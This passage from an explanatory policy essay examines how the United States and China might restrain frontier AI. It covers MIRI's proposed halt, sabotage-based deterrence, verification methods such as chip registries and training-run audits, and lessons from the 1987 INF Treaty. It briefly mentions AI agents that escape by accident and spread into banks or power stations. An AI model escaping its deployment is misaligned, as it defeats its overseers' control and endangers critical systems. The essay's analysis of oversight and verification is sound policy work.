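MIRI would also ban research that makes training much more efficient or makes the agreement harder to verify. The halt would last until development could go ahead safely, which might take decades. MIRI admits that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

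*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain control of the world through AI, first by covertly corrupting its training runs, then by openly launching cyberattacks on its data centres, and finally by bombing them. Knowing this, neither side would make the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

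The threat of sabotage can deter a state even if sabotage isn't certain. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a state gets 4 by racing against a restrained rival and 3 by restraining itself. If sabotage would leave it with 1, racing becomes worse than restraint once the chance of sabotage is above one third. But if dominance were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to be above 78%, and this strategy assumes that dominance is worth a lot.

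Nuclear deterrence depends on an attack that nobody could overlook, but the shift from ordinary AI research to a bid for dominance has no obvious starting point. A state might therefore wait too long or bomb a harmless data centre. Even a successful attack might gain only the weeks it takes to restart a training run from a backup. Agents that escape by accident add to the risk, because a country that feared sabotage could easily mistake the escape for a deliberate attack. The incident channel would be useful under this design too.

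Gradual limits are the closest to what the two governments are doing. The governments could start by warning each other about incidents and using shared testing methods, then tell each other about large training runs, and later agree on how fast capabilities may grow. The early steps require little of either country and would not slow AI development, but they would give officials practice in checking each other's claims.

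Small steps can also make cheating less attractive. Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma every month. A state that cheats in secret gains 1 point a month until its rival notices, then loses 1 point a month because both are racing. If it values each month 5% less than the one before, the first 13 months or so carry half the total weight, so it gains from cheating only if it can hide for longer than that. If it discounts each month by 20%, perhaps because it expects the agreement to collapse anyway, hiding for more than three months is enough. However, if a state can build something decisive before its rival notices, the rival can't punish it afterwards. Limits introduced in steps therefore work best well before either state is able to do that.

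### What inspectors could see

An agreement can bind rivals only if each can find out what the other is doing. The table lists the main ways to do so, most of which governments have not yet tried on each other.

| Method | What exists in December 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | No international one; American sellers keep export records, and a bill in Congress would require tracking | Smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips sold before it began |
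| Data-centre inspection | Companies admit evaluators by invitation; neither state admits the other's inspectors | Undeclared sites |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Any state with good satellites can watch large sites | Small sites, and what a known site is computing |
| Declared training runs | Companies must notify the European Commission about models above 10²⁵ operations; nothing similar exists between states | Runs that nobody declares |
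| Whistle-blowers | California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks | Small secret projects with loyal or frightened staff |

Inspectors could check a declared training run without watching all of it. In the method Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and a record of the training data. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that part of the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would need access to valuable secrets, but could do the work inside the developer's building.

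This does not cover chips the developer never declared. The next table shows how many H100-class chips a hidden run would need to finish in three months, at 40% of peak speed, and how much electricity it would use at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Operations in the hidden run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | about 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
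| 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

Satellites and power records have a good chance of revealing a site that draws 45 megawatts, as much electricity as a small town uses, but a site with 320 chips could fit in an ordinary office building. By the previous section's estimate, the roughly 60,000 chips that prosecutors say smugglers diverted to China could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks if they were gathered in one place. A registry would therefore have to start by counting existing chips, which might take longer than negotiating the limit.

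A hidden training run just above MIRI's limit would not be very dangerous at first, since it would produce a model far weaker than existing ones. That gap shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then in under seven years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what 10²⁶ achieve now. If it falls to a third every year, this will take about four years.

MIRI wants to limit research as well as chips, but research is the hardest part to verify. A better algorithm may begin as an idea on a whiteboard, and researchers can test it on a few chips. Improving an existing open-weight model with 10²³ operations of post-training would take only 32 chips for three months, too few for satellites to find. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers, and noticing when well-known researchers stop publishing.

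Whistle-blowers have exposed secret weapons programmes before, but slowly. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspectors, and it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a scientist defected in 1989.

### The missile treaty of 1987

A better model is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, with inspectors from the other side watching.

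The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. It had made the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked very similar to part of the SS-20 from the outside. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and checked what came out of its gate, using an X-ray scanner to tell the missiles apart. Soviet inspectors did similar work at a plant in Utah.

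This arrangement carries over to AI quite well. Inspectors at a data centre would likewise need a test that separates forbidden training from ordinary use without revealing everything inside. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors at their gates could count new chips. A complete ban was also easier to check than a quota would have been, because finding a single banned missile proved a violation. MIRI's low limit on unregistered chips has the same advantage.

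In other respects, AI differs from missiles. A missile can't copy itself, but anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. Missiles also need flight tests, which other countries can see. AI progress is continuous, as Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race*, so negotiators would have to invent the line that a treaty forbids anyone to cross.

The INF Treaty also required much less than a halt to frontier AI would. It covered only about 4% of American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the missiles had no civilian use. A halt would deprive the United States and China of a technology that both expect to strengthen their whole economies.

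The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is also a warning. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, and the dispute was still unresolved when the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was building missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. Five years would be too long to leave a dispute over AI unresolved, so an AI agreement would need inspections that don't expire and a quick way to settle disputes. It would also need to cover other countries before they caught up with the United States and China.

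### Cheating, power and delay

Many objections to a treaty concern China. An authoritarian government can hide a project more easily and punish anyone who reveals it, whereas American employees talk to journalists and sue their employers. On this view, a treaty would constrain the United States but not China.

Supporters can reply that inspections reveal more about a closed society than about an open one. The United States learned more from inspections at Votkinsk than the Soviet Union learned from inspections in Utah, because the Soviet Union could already read American newspapers. China also has much less compute. If the agreement failed, the United States could resume with more chips, so China would take a risk by cheating on a small scale, since it could get caught. This reply is reasonable while the American advantage in chips lasts. It would be less convincing after a long pause in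 which China built its own chip industry, unless the treaty also limited how many chips each country could make.

Some critics worry less about cheating than about abuse of power by the treaty's enforcers. MIRI's draft would put nearly all advanced AI chips in monitored sites under a system led by the United States and China. The two governments could refuse chips to other countries or secretly use the monitored chips themselves. The draft could reduce this danger by letting inspectors observe chips but never control them, and by having each side inspect the other. But the two powers would still enforce the rules on smaller countries, perhaps by force. A race could concentrate power even more. *The Manhattan Trap* lists damage to liberal democracy among the dangers of racing, because whoever controlled the winning project might no longer need anyone's consent.

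The objection that a treaty would take too long is harder to answer. Talks on the INF Treaty began in 1981 and took six years. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Britain's summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham's appeal. By then, the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents will have passed. Burnham has said that waiting for the summit would be too slow.

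In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that countries cooperate faster when they begin with a shared problem, such as a pandemic, than when they negotiate principles. He analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found that they increasingly agree on the goals of AI governance, even where their methods differ. Most of his examples involve using AI well, which doesn't require any country to give up a lead. Escaped AI agents may be the closest the United States and China have to a shared problem, because neither government wants them in its banks or power stations.

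The two governments can move quickly when little is at stake. They revived the subject in May and agreed on an incident channel in September. A limit on training would require far more of them, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. A serious accident could speed up an agreement. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline and about another month to agree on a partial ban on nuclear tests. They had been discussing a test ban for years, so they had drafts ready when the crisis made them want a ban.
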